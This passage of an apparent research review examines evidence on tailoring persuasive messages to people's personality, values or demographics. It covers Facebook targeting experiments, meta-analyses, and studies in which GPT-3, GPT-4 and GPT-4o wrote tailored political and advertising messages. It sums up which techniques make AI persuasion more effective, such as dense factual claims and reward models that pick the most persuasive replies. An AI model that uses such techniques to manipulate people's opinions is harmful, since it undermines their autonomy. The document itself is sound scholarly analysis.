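Mauldin and colleagues warned that ideas drawn from segment data need independent validation. The bank later tested some advertisements, and headlines about 24-hour access did worse than advertisements that dramatised problems the machine could solve. But Mauldin and colleagues do not report whether the two segments responded differently.

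Experiments comparing messages across AIO or VALS segments may exist in old journals or advertising agencies' files, but none seems to have become a standard reference for supporters of the method.

A health study comes closer, though its segments are not AIO or VALS types. *Development of a new segmentation algorithm for "precontemplation" stage in lifestyle change* (2026) divided people at high risk of lifestyle-related diseases into segments, showed them different messages and measured their intentions to change. The messages' effects differed by segment for two of the three outcomes, general health management and moderate exercise. These differences were small, with partial eta squared (the share of otherwise unexplained variation that an effect accounts for) at 0.008 and 0.005. Messages about immediate, achievable actions worked best across the segments, so sending everyone that kind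 of message might have done about as well as tailoring.

### Image, quality and personality

Psychologists studied tailoring more directly, using personality traits instead of lifestyle types. In 1985 Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono published three experiments on self-monitoring, which is how much people adjust their behaviour to fit the situation. They expected high self-monitors to care about the image a product gives them and low self-monitors to care about its quality.

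In one experiment, students compared pairs of advertisements with the same picture but different words. For example, one coffee advertisement promised a cosy evening, while the other described the flavours. High self-monitors preferred the image advertisements and low self-monitors preferred the quality ones. The other experiments found similar patterns in how much students would pay for the products and in whether they would try a new shampoo.

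Snyder and DeBono measured a matching effect, in which each group preferred a different message. This is promising for tailoring, but a shampoo advertisement can say both that the product cleans well and that it makes hair look good. The experiment didn't include a combined advertisement like this, so its results don't establish whether choosing one appeal for each reader works better than giving everyone both.

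Hirsh and colleagues (2012), in *Personalized Persuasion*, extended the idea to the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They wrote five advertisements for one product, each aimed at people high in one trait, and collected ratings from 324 people. The better an advertisement fitted someone's personality, the more favourably they rated it. The product was a phone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*.

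This is another matching effect, and it was measured by people's opinion of the advertisement, which is only a proxy for persuasion. Sending everyone the best of the five might still have worked as well as tailoring.

Researchers' terms can hide the difference between the two measures. Carrella and colleagues, for example, describe their experiments on political advertisements as comparing "targeted vs. non-targeted messages". Their non-targeted advertisements were mismatched to the reader's level of openness, not generic, so the experiments also measured a matching effect.

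### The Facebook experiments

The best-known evidence for psychological tailoring comes from three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had "liked". They had a database of users' Likes and scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. For each end of a trait, they picked ten Likes whose fans had particularly high or low average scores. Fans of "Stargate", for instance, counted as introverts, and fans of "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

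The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, with some advertisements written for introverts and others for extraverts. It reached 3.1 million users in a week and led to 390 purchases. Users who saw an advertisement that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as users who saw a mismatched one, though no more likely to click. The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 users and led to 500 installations. Users who saw a matching advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

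Both ratios are matching effects, but Matz and colleagues published the counts for every combination of advertisement and audience, which is enough to estimate what would have happened if everyone had received the same advertisement. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, and its last column weights the two audiences equally.

| What people saw | Audience low in the trait | Audience high in the trait | Average |
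| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty retailer: advertisement for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Beauty retailer: advertisement for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| Beauty retailer: each audience's own advertisement | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.1 |
| Crossword app: advertisement for low openness | 956 | 537 | 746 |
| Crossword app: advertisement for high openness | 415 | 478 | 446 |
| Crossword app: each audience's own advertisement | 956 | 478 | 717 |

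For the beauty retailer, tailoring produced about 11% more purchases than showing everyone the introverted advertisement, much less than the 54% advantage of matched over mismatched advertisements. All of that 11% came from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing their own advertisement and 90 after seeing the introverted one, a difference that could be due to chance.

For the crossword app, tailoring did about 4% worse than showing everyone the advertisement for people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing that advertisement than after seeing the one meant for them, although Matz and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance. The matching effect was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from people low in openness.

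These estimates of the gain from tailoring are rough. Neither advertisement was meant to appeal to everyone, so a good generic one might have done better than both. On the other hand, picking the better advertisement after seeing the results gives it a slight advantage.

The third campaign was closer to a direct test of the tailoring gain. It promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. Some saw the company's standard advertisement, which promised intense action, while others saw one suggesting a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The installation rate was 0.32% for the standard advertisement and 0.37% for the tailored one, a difference of about five installations per 10,000 people reached.

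However, the company's standard advertisement may not have been the best generic one it could have used. The campaign also had no extraverted audience, so the tailored advertisement may have done better partly because it appealed more to everybody. Matz and colleagues say that an additional analysis showed broader appeal was not the whole explanation.

### Did the right people see the advertisements?

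In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Facebook chooses which advertisement to show someone through an auction that depends partly on a prediction of how that person will respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. If Facebook showed the introverted beauty advertisement to people who were already more likely to buy, it would be followed by more purchases even if its wording made no difference.

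Evidence from Meta has since confirmed that this happens. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare campaigns without a control group. They checked whether the people who saw each version were alike in age, sex, activity on the platform and 72 other measures that Meta uses to select advertisements. The groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of these comparisons, but in only 0.16% of those from Meta's Lift tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a control group that the system keeps from seeing it.

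Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and the fifth is Gordon, one of the original critics. They consider the imbalance a deliberate feature because advertisers usually want to know how a campaign will perform when Facebook chooses the audience, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the wording worked. They found no sign of imbalance when both versions had identical settings, such as budget, bidding and ad placement, but only three of the tests in their main sample met the strictest conditions.

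These tests took place in 2025, so they cannot show how much uneven delivery affected the earlier campaigns, but the crossword figures give some reason for concern. Among people low in openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 users and the mismatched one 8,926. The campaign also ran on Facebook, Instagram and a network of other apps and sites, and Burtch and colleagues warn that letting Meta choose where advertisements appear can send different versions to different kinds of people.

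Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithms were highly unlikely to explain their results. The first two campaigns are partly protected against this problem because each advertisement went to both audiences. If the algorithms always found better customers for the introverted advertisement, for example, its sales would rise among both introverts and extraverts, which wouldn't look like a benefit of matching. The results also held after the researchers controlled for age and, in the second campaign, gender.

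This makes the simplest version of the objection less likely, but the algorithm may still have found especially good prospects for the matching advertisements. Laboratory experiments with random assignment found similar patterns, so some of the matching effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The third campaign is the most vulnerable to the objection because it had only one audience, though it came closest to measuring a tailoring gain.

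### What the meta-analyses pooled

Seth Noar, Christina Benac and Melissa Harris combined 57 studies of tailored health leaflets, letters and other printed materials in 2007. In a typical study, people answered questions about a habit such as smoking, and a computer assembled advice to suit their answers. The average effect on behaviour was a correlation of r = .074. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, the change rate would be about 54% among those who received tailored material and 46% among the rest.

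The gain from tailoring alone was probably smaller than this average of .074. Some studies compared tailored messages with generic material, but others compared them with no material, and the type of comparison affected the results. Where the comparison group received nothing, the difference also includes the effect of getting any advice at all.

The researchers tailored most of this material to how people related to the behaviour, such as how ready they were to quit smoking or how confident they felt that they could. The results are therefore better evidence for grouping people by factors that bear on the decision than for grouping them by lifestyle.

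In a 2022 meta-analysis of motivational matching, Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found a larger average effect, r = .20, or roughly 60% against 40% by the same conversion. In one experiment of this kind, as described by the University of California, Santa Barbara, researchers told some of 136 students about the benefits of flossing and others about the harm of not flossing. Students who were generally motivated by rewards responded to the first message, and those motivated by avoiding harm responded to the second.

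The flossing study measured a matching effect, and so did much of the research in the 2022 meta-analysis. A matched message usually has a larger advantage over a mismatched message than over a generic one, so the larger average is not evidence that motives are a better basis for tailoring than the characteristics used in the health studies. The finding that matching has a larger advantage over conflicting messages is itself tentative, because it comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

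Publication bias may have inflated both averages, because journals are more likely to publish studies in which tailoring worked. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If journals published only significant positive results, every published study of that size would report at least about .20, even if the true figure were .05. This is a good reason to give more weight to large experiments that researchers would have published whatever the result, though it doesn't mean that the average of .20 is an artefact.

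### Political messages and stronger comparisons

Political scientists have more often compared tailored messages with those a campaign might otherwise send. *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* used several survey experiments to test whether members of a group prefer candidates who appeal to that group in particular over candidates who make broad appeals. This comparison measures something close to a tailoring gain. Voters rarely preferred the targeted appeal, and people outside the group who received it by mistake penalised the candidate enough to cancel out the benefits.

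If segments are unreliable, many people would get messages tailored to the wrong segment. Suppose a tailored message does 1 point better than a generic one among people who belong to the segment, but 4 points worse among people placed there by mistake. If one person in five is in the wrong segment, the average gain is zero (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4), and if three in ten are, tailoring loses half a point. A persuader with an unreliable questionnaire may do better to ignore it, even if the tailored message works on people who belong to the segment.

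A campaign can also use data to choose among existing advertisements instead of writing new ones. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested this during the 2020 US presidential election with five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. Some participants saw one at random, and their answers were used to train a model to predict which advertisement would most damage another person's view of Biden. The model's choices had no significant average advantage over random ones, though there were signs of an effect in particular groups. The experiment measured neither a tailoring gain nor a matching effect as defined here, because a randomly chosen advertisement may be good, bad or mismatched. But random choice is a fairly weak baseline, and the best of the five advertisements would probably have been harder to beat.

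Ben Tappin and colleagues did compare tailoring with the best single message, in the experiment that found an advantage of up to 70%. This experiment is the strongest evidence here that tailoring helps, mainly because the researchers used answers from more than 23,000 people both to find the best single advertisement and to train the model that picked the targeted ones, then tested these choices on a new sample. Testing on new people matters because the advertisement that scores best in a group often does so partly by luck, and its advantage tends to shrink when others see it. Some of the advertisements promoted the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the rest promoted universal basic income.

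The gain varied substantially between the two policies, according to MIT News, and was mainly visible for one of them, according to the published paper's abstract. An evaluation that tested tailoring on one topic could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about others. The gain was also smaller in a second experiment, where the campaign used people's characteristics to decide which policy to talk to them about.

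The researchers tried tailoring to between one and four characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values, and one worked as well as several. This is discouraging for psychographic segments, which combine many characteristics. But the experiment may have been too small to find complicated patterns. If there were 20 advertisements for each policy (an invented figure), about 575 people would have seen each one. Four characteristics with three levels each would divide those people into 81 groups of about seven, too few to show which advertisement works best in any group. A model can learn from similar groups, but it still needs much more data to find a pattern involving four characteristics than one involving party alone.

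David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that political campaigns find such data harder to collect than companies do. Companies can see who bought their product and keep improving their choices, but campaigns rarely learn whose minds they changed.

LSE's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) found that broad appeals on climate policy could shift attitudes in the UK, and that very narrow targeting was not a uniquely powerful way to persuade people. The researchers chose climate policy because it seemed suited to tailoring. Different groups prefer different policies, so it should be hard to please them all with one message.

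## Language-model messages written to psychological profiles

Copywriters used to have to write every version of a tailored message, which limited how finely an advertiser could divide an audience. A language model can write a new version for each reader in seconds. Several research groups have tested such messages on people, tailoring them mostly to personality traits and sometimes to moral values. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a model wrote for a VALS type or an AIO segment, so the personality experiments are the closest evidence on whether models could use psychographic segments.

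### Advertisements for extraverts and introverts

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments across four studies with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They report 1,788 participants, but 297 of these had already taken part in an earlier study.

The researchers' prompts contained very little about the reader. For extraverts, they asked GPT-3 to "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". For introverts, they changed the last words to "reserved and quiet". Other messages addressed regulatory focus, which is whether someone cares more about making gains or avoiding losses. The climate speeches addressed moral foundations, five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that people weigh differently when they judge right and wrong.

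The table shows where a match between message and reader made a statistically significant difference.

| Study | People | Messages | Compared with | Outcome | Match helped | No clear effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 120 | iPhone advertisements | Opposite end of the trait | Preferred advertisement | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion | Agreeableness |
| 1b | 471 | iPhone advertisements | Opposite end of the trait | Preferred advertisement | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion | Agreeableness |
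| 2 | 192 | Sneaker advertisements | Opposite end of the trait | Preferred advertisement | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| 2 | 192 | Messages about exercise | Opposite focus | Preferred message | None | Regulatory focus |
| 2 | 192 | Speeches on climate action | Speeches for other moral foundations | Share of 100 points | Loyalty, fairness, authority, political ideology | Care, purity |
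| 3a | 192 | iPhone advertisements | Advertisements for other traits | Rated persuasiveness | Openness, extraversion | None |
| 3a | 192 | iPhone advertisements | Advertisements for other traits | Willingness to pay | Extraversion | Openness |
| 3b | 196 | Speeches on climate action | Speeches for the other political side | Rating, willingness to donate | Political ideology (both outcomes) | None |
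| 3c | 320 | One iPhone advertisement and one speech each | Mismatched message | Rated persuasiveness | Extraversion, political ideology | None |
| 3c | 320 | One iPhone advertisement and one speech each | Mismatched message | Willingness to pay or donate | None | Extraversion, political ideology |
| 4 | 297 | Advertisements for a weekend in Rome | Generic advertisement | Rating, willingness to pay | Reader's most extreme trait (both outcomes) | None |
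| 4 | 297 | Sneaker advertisements | Generic advertisement | Rating, willingness to pay | None | Reader's most extreme trait (both outcomes) |

The researchers counted 20 of 33 effects as significant, far more than chance would produce. But before Study 4, every comparison was with a message written for a different kind of reader. Most of the favourable results therefore show that matched messages did better than mismatched ones, although the paper's summary contrasts personalised messages with "non-personalized" ones.

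In Study 1 and most of Study 2, participants marked their preference between two messages on an 11-point scale. This format keeps people who love iPhones from rating every iPhone advertisement highly, but it can't show whether either message was any good, because someone who found both useless could still strongly prefer one.

Study 3c was the strictest test of matching. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and each person saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement and one version of the speech. People rated matched messages as more persuasive, but matching had no clear effect on what they would pay or donate. Extraverts were willing to spend more on the iPhone whichever advertisement they saw.

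In Study 1b, telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements, or that it had tailored them to different personalities, did not detectably change the matching effects.

### Compared with a generic advertisement

For Study 4, Matz and colleagues invited back people whose personality they had measured six to nine months earlier. They picked each person's most extreme trait out of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and had GPT-3.5 write advertisements tailored to it. One advertisement for people low in conscientiousness encouraged them to sleep in and forget about schedules in Rome. Participants also saw a generic advertisement for each product, chosen at random from five.

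People who first saw the tailored Rome advertisement rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one. They were also willing to pay $117 more for the trip, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about $5 to $230. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the difference fell to $58. For the sneakers, neither comparison showed a clear advantage. The researchers plausibly suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a shoe, but two products are too few to test the idea.

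Study 4 compares tailored advertisements with generic ones, which is the right way to measure a gain from tailoring. But no one was shown an advertisement written for a different profile, so the study can't establish that the gain came from matching the advertisement to the reader. The extra instructions may have just produced livelier copy. In the published examples, the generic Rome advertisement has about 70 words and the three tailored ones have between 90 and 120. An introvert might also have preferred the extravert's version to the generic one.

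The study also suggests that personality segments can be fairly stable. When participants retook the personality questionnaire, their new scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with their old ones. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people would move between the high and low halves of a trait with that correlation, compared with about 30% at the 0.60 correlation that Tigert found for many AIO questions.

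Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, compared messages that a newer model, GPT-4o, wrote with and without personality data. Ninety people who intended to exercise recalled five moments from the past week and described each in detail, including their mood, the weather and what they were doing. GPT-4o determined whether to send a message encouraging physical activity at each moment and, if so, wrote one. Four of the eight set-ups gave the model the person's Big Five scores. Participants then rated the 2,345 resulting messages.

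Adding personality scores did not detectably improve ratings of individual messages on any measure. People who received a larger share of personality-based messages did find the messages more personal and appropriate overall, but that share depended on when the model sent messages, so the people or their situations may explain the difference. The messages written without personality data still drew on each person's situation. The result therefore suggests that personality adds little once a model has information about what someone is doing and what is stopping them from exercising, though the evidence comes only from 90 people rating hypothetical messages in retrospect.

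### Political advertisements matched to openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested a single trait, openness to experience, on British participants. They began with ten real political advertisements from Facebook, and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, of 440 and 804 people, participants rated every advertisement from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. Ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 respectively for each standard deviation of distance between the participant's openness and the advertisement's.

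The researchers then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite existing advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's versions. The matching effect shrank to 0.01 for GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and to 0.03 for ChatGPT, which was significant.

Real advertisements differ in what they support as well as in how they are written. An advertisement that appeals to open people may promote a cause they already favour, in which case their agreement with the cause would look like a benefit of matching. Rewriting the same advertisement for both groups removes most of this problem, which may be why the effect became smaller, though the models may also have been poor at rewriting. Neither pair of studies included a generic version.

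Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning would protect people, using real advertisements that a language model had classified by openness but had not written. The three studies had 666, 432 and 669 participants, all from the top or bottom 30% of openness scores. Each participant rated five mismatched advertisements, five matched ones, and five matched ones behind a pop-up. In the later studies, the pop-up said that the advertisement seemed to use a style tailored to appeal to the participant.

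The warning lowered ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and only the largest reduction was statistically significant. The researchers treated any effect below about 0.13 points as practically zero, so they concluded that the warning made no meaningful difference. But the advantage that the warning failed to remove was also small. Matched advertisements beat mismatched ones by only 0.15 to 0.22 points, not far above the same threshold, in an audience that excluded everyone with middling openness.

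### When most readers prefer the same message

When a language model adapts the style of a message, it can also change the substance. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) showed this with GPT-4 and 618 mostly young, highly educated people in China. In the first study, the model wrote messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Ten psychology graduate students correctly identified the intended trait level of every message. Yet matching messages to people's trait levels made a clear difference in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, which was vaccination and conscientiousness.

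The smartwatch advertisement for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included little about its uses. The version for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments, which are the main reasons to buy one. In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 to cover the same features in both versions, and matching made a clear difference in three of the four combinations. In a third study, with five new topics, matching had significant effects on 16 of 18 measures.

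These results suggest that earlier experiments may have underestimated the effect of matching by letting models drop their best arguments. But Xu and colleagues also found that readers of all personalities often preferred the same version. For a music festival, people preferred the advertisement written for extraverts by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. The largest difference between high and low scorers on any topic in that study was 0.68 standard deviations. Even if the difference for the festival were that large, introverts' preference would be only about 0.34 below the overall average, so they would still prefer the extraverted version on average. An advertiser would therefore do better by sending everyone that version than by matching the message to each group.

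In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone, aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. They also used human-written advertisements from an earlier study. Each of 400 Americans rated one of the four advertisements for appeal and said how likely they were to buy the phone or look for more information. Readers high in openness rated the model's openness advertisement between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 on these measures, compared with about 3.7 among other readers. Readers high in neuroticism rated the model's neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than other readers did, though the differences could be due to chance.

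This design compares different readers of the same advertisement instead of different advertisements for the same kind of reader. Open people may be more interested in new phones, just as the extraverts in Study 3c would pay more for an iPhone whatever the advertisement said. The experiment had no generic message, although the researchers say that open people responded better to the model's messages than to generic ones. When participants saw all four advertisements together, the two written for openness received 58% of the choices, which also suggests that one appeal may suit most of an audience.

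### Rating a message and being persuaded by it

Participants in these experiments judged messages or said what they would buy, pay or donate. None of the experiments compared the opinions of people who read a tailored message with those of a control group. A high rating may mean that a message changed the reader's mind, but it may also mean that the reader already agreed, enjoyed the writing or thought the message would persuade other people.

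The distinction matters especially for tailoring, because a message can feel written for someone without giving them a reason to change their mind. An extravert may enjoy an advertisement about parties in Rome but have no more intention of going than before. Asking people how much a message changed their views doesn't solve the problem, since they may instead report how they already felt about the subject.

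Simchon and colleagues defend ratings with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between self-reported persuasion and measures of attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves about 83% of the variation in those measures unexplained. Carrella and colleagues also cite a longitudinal experiment in which anti-vaping advertisements that young people initially perceived as more persuasive later left them less susceptible to vaping. They add that their rating scale includes intentions, such as whether someone would click on a link.

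Critics reply that a correlation between individuals' ratings and how far they are persuaded does not show which message works better. Suppose readers give message A an average rating of 5 out of 7 and message B a 4, but A moves opinion by 3 points and B by 6. Among the readers of each message, those who gave higher ratings may well have changed their opinions more. Ratings would then predict which readers were persuaded more, but an evaluator who chose the higher-rated message would pick the less persuasive one.

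People's ratings of messages have not always matched their behaviour. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, surveyed people about advertisements that they also ran on Meta's platforms. Most of the demographic groups surveyed preferred the non-personalised version, but it did no better than the others online. When older adults judged what would appeal to their peers, they favoured the only style of tailoring that significantly reduced engagement. Meta's delivery algorithm may have contributed to the mismatch, and likes and comments do not measure persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites experiments with a similar pattern, in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy in conversations about charity but did not consistently change donations.

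The favourable results therefore show that people often like messages that suit their personality, and sometimes say they would pay more after reading them, but not how many opinions such messages would change. Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, and compare this with the narrow margins in elections. But their simulation counts someone as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above the middle of the persuasiveness scale, so it doesn't measure how many people would vote differently.

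Tailoring may still change behaviour, despite the weaker results for willingness to pay. In Study 3c, matching raised ratings of the iPhone advertisement by 0.25 standard deviations and willingness to pay by 0.04. But with 320 participants, the experiment was too small to rule out an equally large effect on willingness to pay, where the confidence interval reaches 0.27.

### Newer models and fuller profiles

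The models in most of these experiments are long out of date. Researchers have replicated the basic matching effect with GPT-4, including for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but only in ratings. The evidence for an advantage over a generic message comes from the Rome advertisements, which GPT-3.5 wrote, and none of these experiments repeats that comparison with a newer model. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-4o, but it fitted every message to the reader's situation, so their study had no generic message for comparison.

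Meguellati and colleagues used newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4) in a second study, but they no longer tailored the advertisements. The models wrote advertisements based on general principles such as authority and scarcity, an image generator illustrated them, and one of the researchers picked the best. Of 800 participants, 59% preferred the AI-made advertisement to a human-made one. If newer models write better generic messages, tailored messages must be more persuasive to outperform them. But newer models may also be better at tailoring, so the gain from tailoring could grow or shrink.

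Several other projects measure how well models tailor messages without measuring the effect on people. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, prompted 19 models to persuade people with different traits. The models used more words about achievement for conscientious people and more words about anxiety for neurotic ones, but nobody tested the messages on readers. Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debunking Effectiveness through LLM-based Personality Adaptation*, tailored corrections of fake news to the Big Five and had another language model judge them. *PVP* (2025) provides ratings of persuasive images alongside viewers' personality traits, values and moral foundations. Researchers could use it to look for segments with different tastes, but only as measured by ratings.

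A psychographic segment also describes several characteristics at once, while most of these experiments used one trait at a time. Matz and colleagues originally planned to give ChatGPT a whole personality profile. In their trials, it wrote one sentence each for the person's openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, rather than a message for someone who combined all three, so they used each person's most extreme trait instead. A current model would probably write something less mechanical, but these experiments did not test whether a fuller profile makes its messages more persuasive.

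## Language models given other data about the listener

A persuader is more likely to know a stranger's age and political party than how extraverted the stranger is, so researchers have also tested models given demographic facts, prior opinions or readings from the listener's body. Most of these experiments measured opinions or donations as well as ratings of messages, and several included a generic message for comparison. They are therefore better evidence of how much tailoring helps than most of the personality experiments.

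### Ten facts about the reader

Hackenburg and Margetts collected ten facts about each participant: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 received up to nine of them and had to use them to choose its arguments, tone and style. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion relative to the control group.

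| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Mismatched | Tailoring gain | Matching effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | +1.65 | −0.01 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | −4.65 | +3.08 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | −2.75 | +4.66 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.66 | +0.27 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 | +1.71 |

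(The averages give more weight to the issues with more precise estimates.)

As with NATO alone, the sign of the average depends on the comparison. Tailoring added 1.71 points relative to mismatched messages but subtracted 1.37 points relative to generic ones. Neither average is statistically significant (P = 0.152 and P = 0.226). The P-values imply 95% intervals of about −0.6 to 4 points for the matching effect and −3.6 to 0.8 for the tailoring gain, so the results are compatible with a small benefit from tailoring but not a large one.

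Of the three averages, only those for the generic and mismatched messages differed significantly from each other (P = 0.016). GPT-4 therefore did worse with false information about the reader than with no information, which is the experiment's clearest overall finding about tailoring.

On digital privacy, messages written from true and false attributes did equally well, and both did slightly better than the generic message. This difference could easily be chance. If it was real, the accuracy of the data can't have caused it, since false attributes worked as well as true ones. The prompts also described GPT-4 differently, as an expert in "microtargeting techniques" in one and as an expert in persuasion in the other. The measured gain from tailoring therefore includes any effect of that wording.

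More data about the listener did not clearly make messages more persuasive. Each extra attribute added an average of 0.13 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did about as well as messages based on one. No single attribute, including party, stood out.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what people in a group believe. Or it may identify a group's most common view correctly but write as if every member held it, so that every Democrat gets a message for the typical Democrat. A better model could fix the last two problems, but if the first explanation is right, the data would help even a better model very little.

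### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

One of Teeny and Matz's two objections to this experiment was that GPT-4 had hardly tailored its messages. Participants' answers give this some support. Those who read a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say that their message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Most participants thought that every kind of message would appeal to a broad range of readers.

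In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts accepted this point. However, at least on NATO, messages tailored to the wrong attributes lost nearly all of their effect. Weak tailoring may explain why correct data did not help, but it explains less well why incorrect data made messages less persuasive.

The other objection was that demographic facts are the wrong data. Hackenburg and Margetts defended their choice of attributes and replied that they had never claimed AI could not benefit from personalisation. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and thought later experiments might find an advantage. They also pointed out that several studies cited against them had not measured attitude change. This is fair, since the experiments with personality-matched messages relied mostly on ratings.

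Teeny remains optimistic about tailoring. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion*, he says AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence", because a company could potentially address each customer like a salesperson who had "all the information possible". Ten survey answers provide much less information than that, so the experiment does not refute him. But his claim about what AI could do needs separate evidence.

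### Generic, tailored and interactive messages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, repeated the comparison with another design. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring political and social views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position in one of four ways:

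- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's demographics, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly, also with the person's background
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order, but neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The treatments generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview, expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

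Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. Their results therefore rule out the large benefits that some theories of persuasion predict, but not a one-point gain. When the generic message moves people by only three points, a message that moves them by four is a third more persuasive.

Argyle and colleagues also checked what GPT-4 had changed when it tailored the messages. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters. But when another model summarised the main argument of each text in one sentence, the summaries from all four treatments overlapped heavily. The researchers count this as a strength, because differences in argument quality would not distort the comparison. It also suggests that GPT-4 mostly changed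 the presentation and drew on the same stock of arguments with or without personal data, which is less ambitious than finding a different argument for each person's motives.

### A small gain in a very large study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 participants, enough to detect gains that Argyle and colleagues would have missed. They supplied people's opinions and reasons, and sometimes demographic and political facts, in the model's instructions, in the conversations used to train it, or through a reward model. At every turn, the reward model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be and chose the best.

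Personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect when pooled across methods and experiments, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is almost certainly real but less than a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points.

This comparison may understate how much a model benefits from knowing its audience, because a chatbot given no personal data beforehand can still learn about people as it talks to them. For example, someone who objects that a policy would raise their rent reveals a concern and is probably a tenant. The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to what the model learns in conversation. That is the right comparison for a chatbot, but a leaflet writer, who gets no replies, might gain more from the same profile.

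### Information as a rival explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. A prompt to supply facts and evidence increased the persuasive effect by 2.29 points over the basic prompt, more than five times the gain from personal data. The next-best strategy added 1.37 points.

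Moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's core moral values, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both strategies resemble psychographic persuasion, but the models had no questionnaire measuring anyone's moral values, so they had to guess them or infer them from the conversation. The result is stronger evidence against telling a chatbot to appeal to people's values than against giving it an accurate profile of those values.

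The researchers think these differences are mainly due to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. By that measure, using all the personal data had about the same effect as adding one or two claims.

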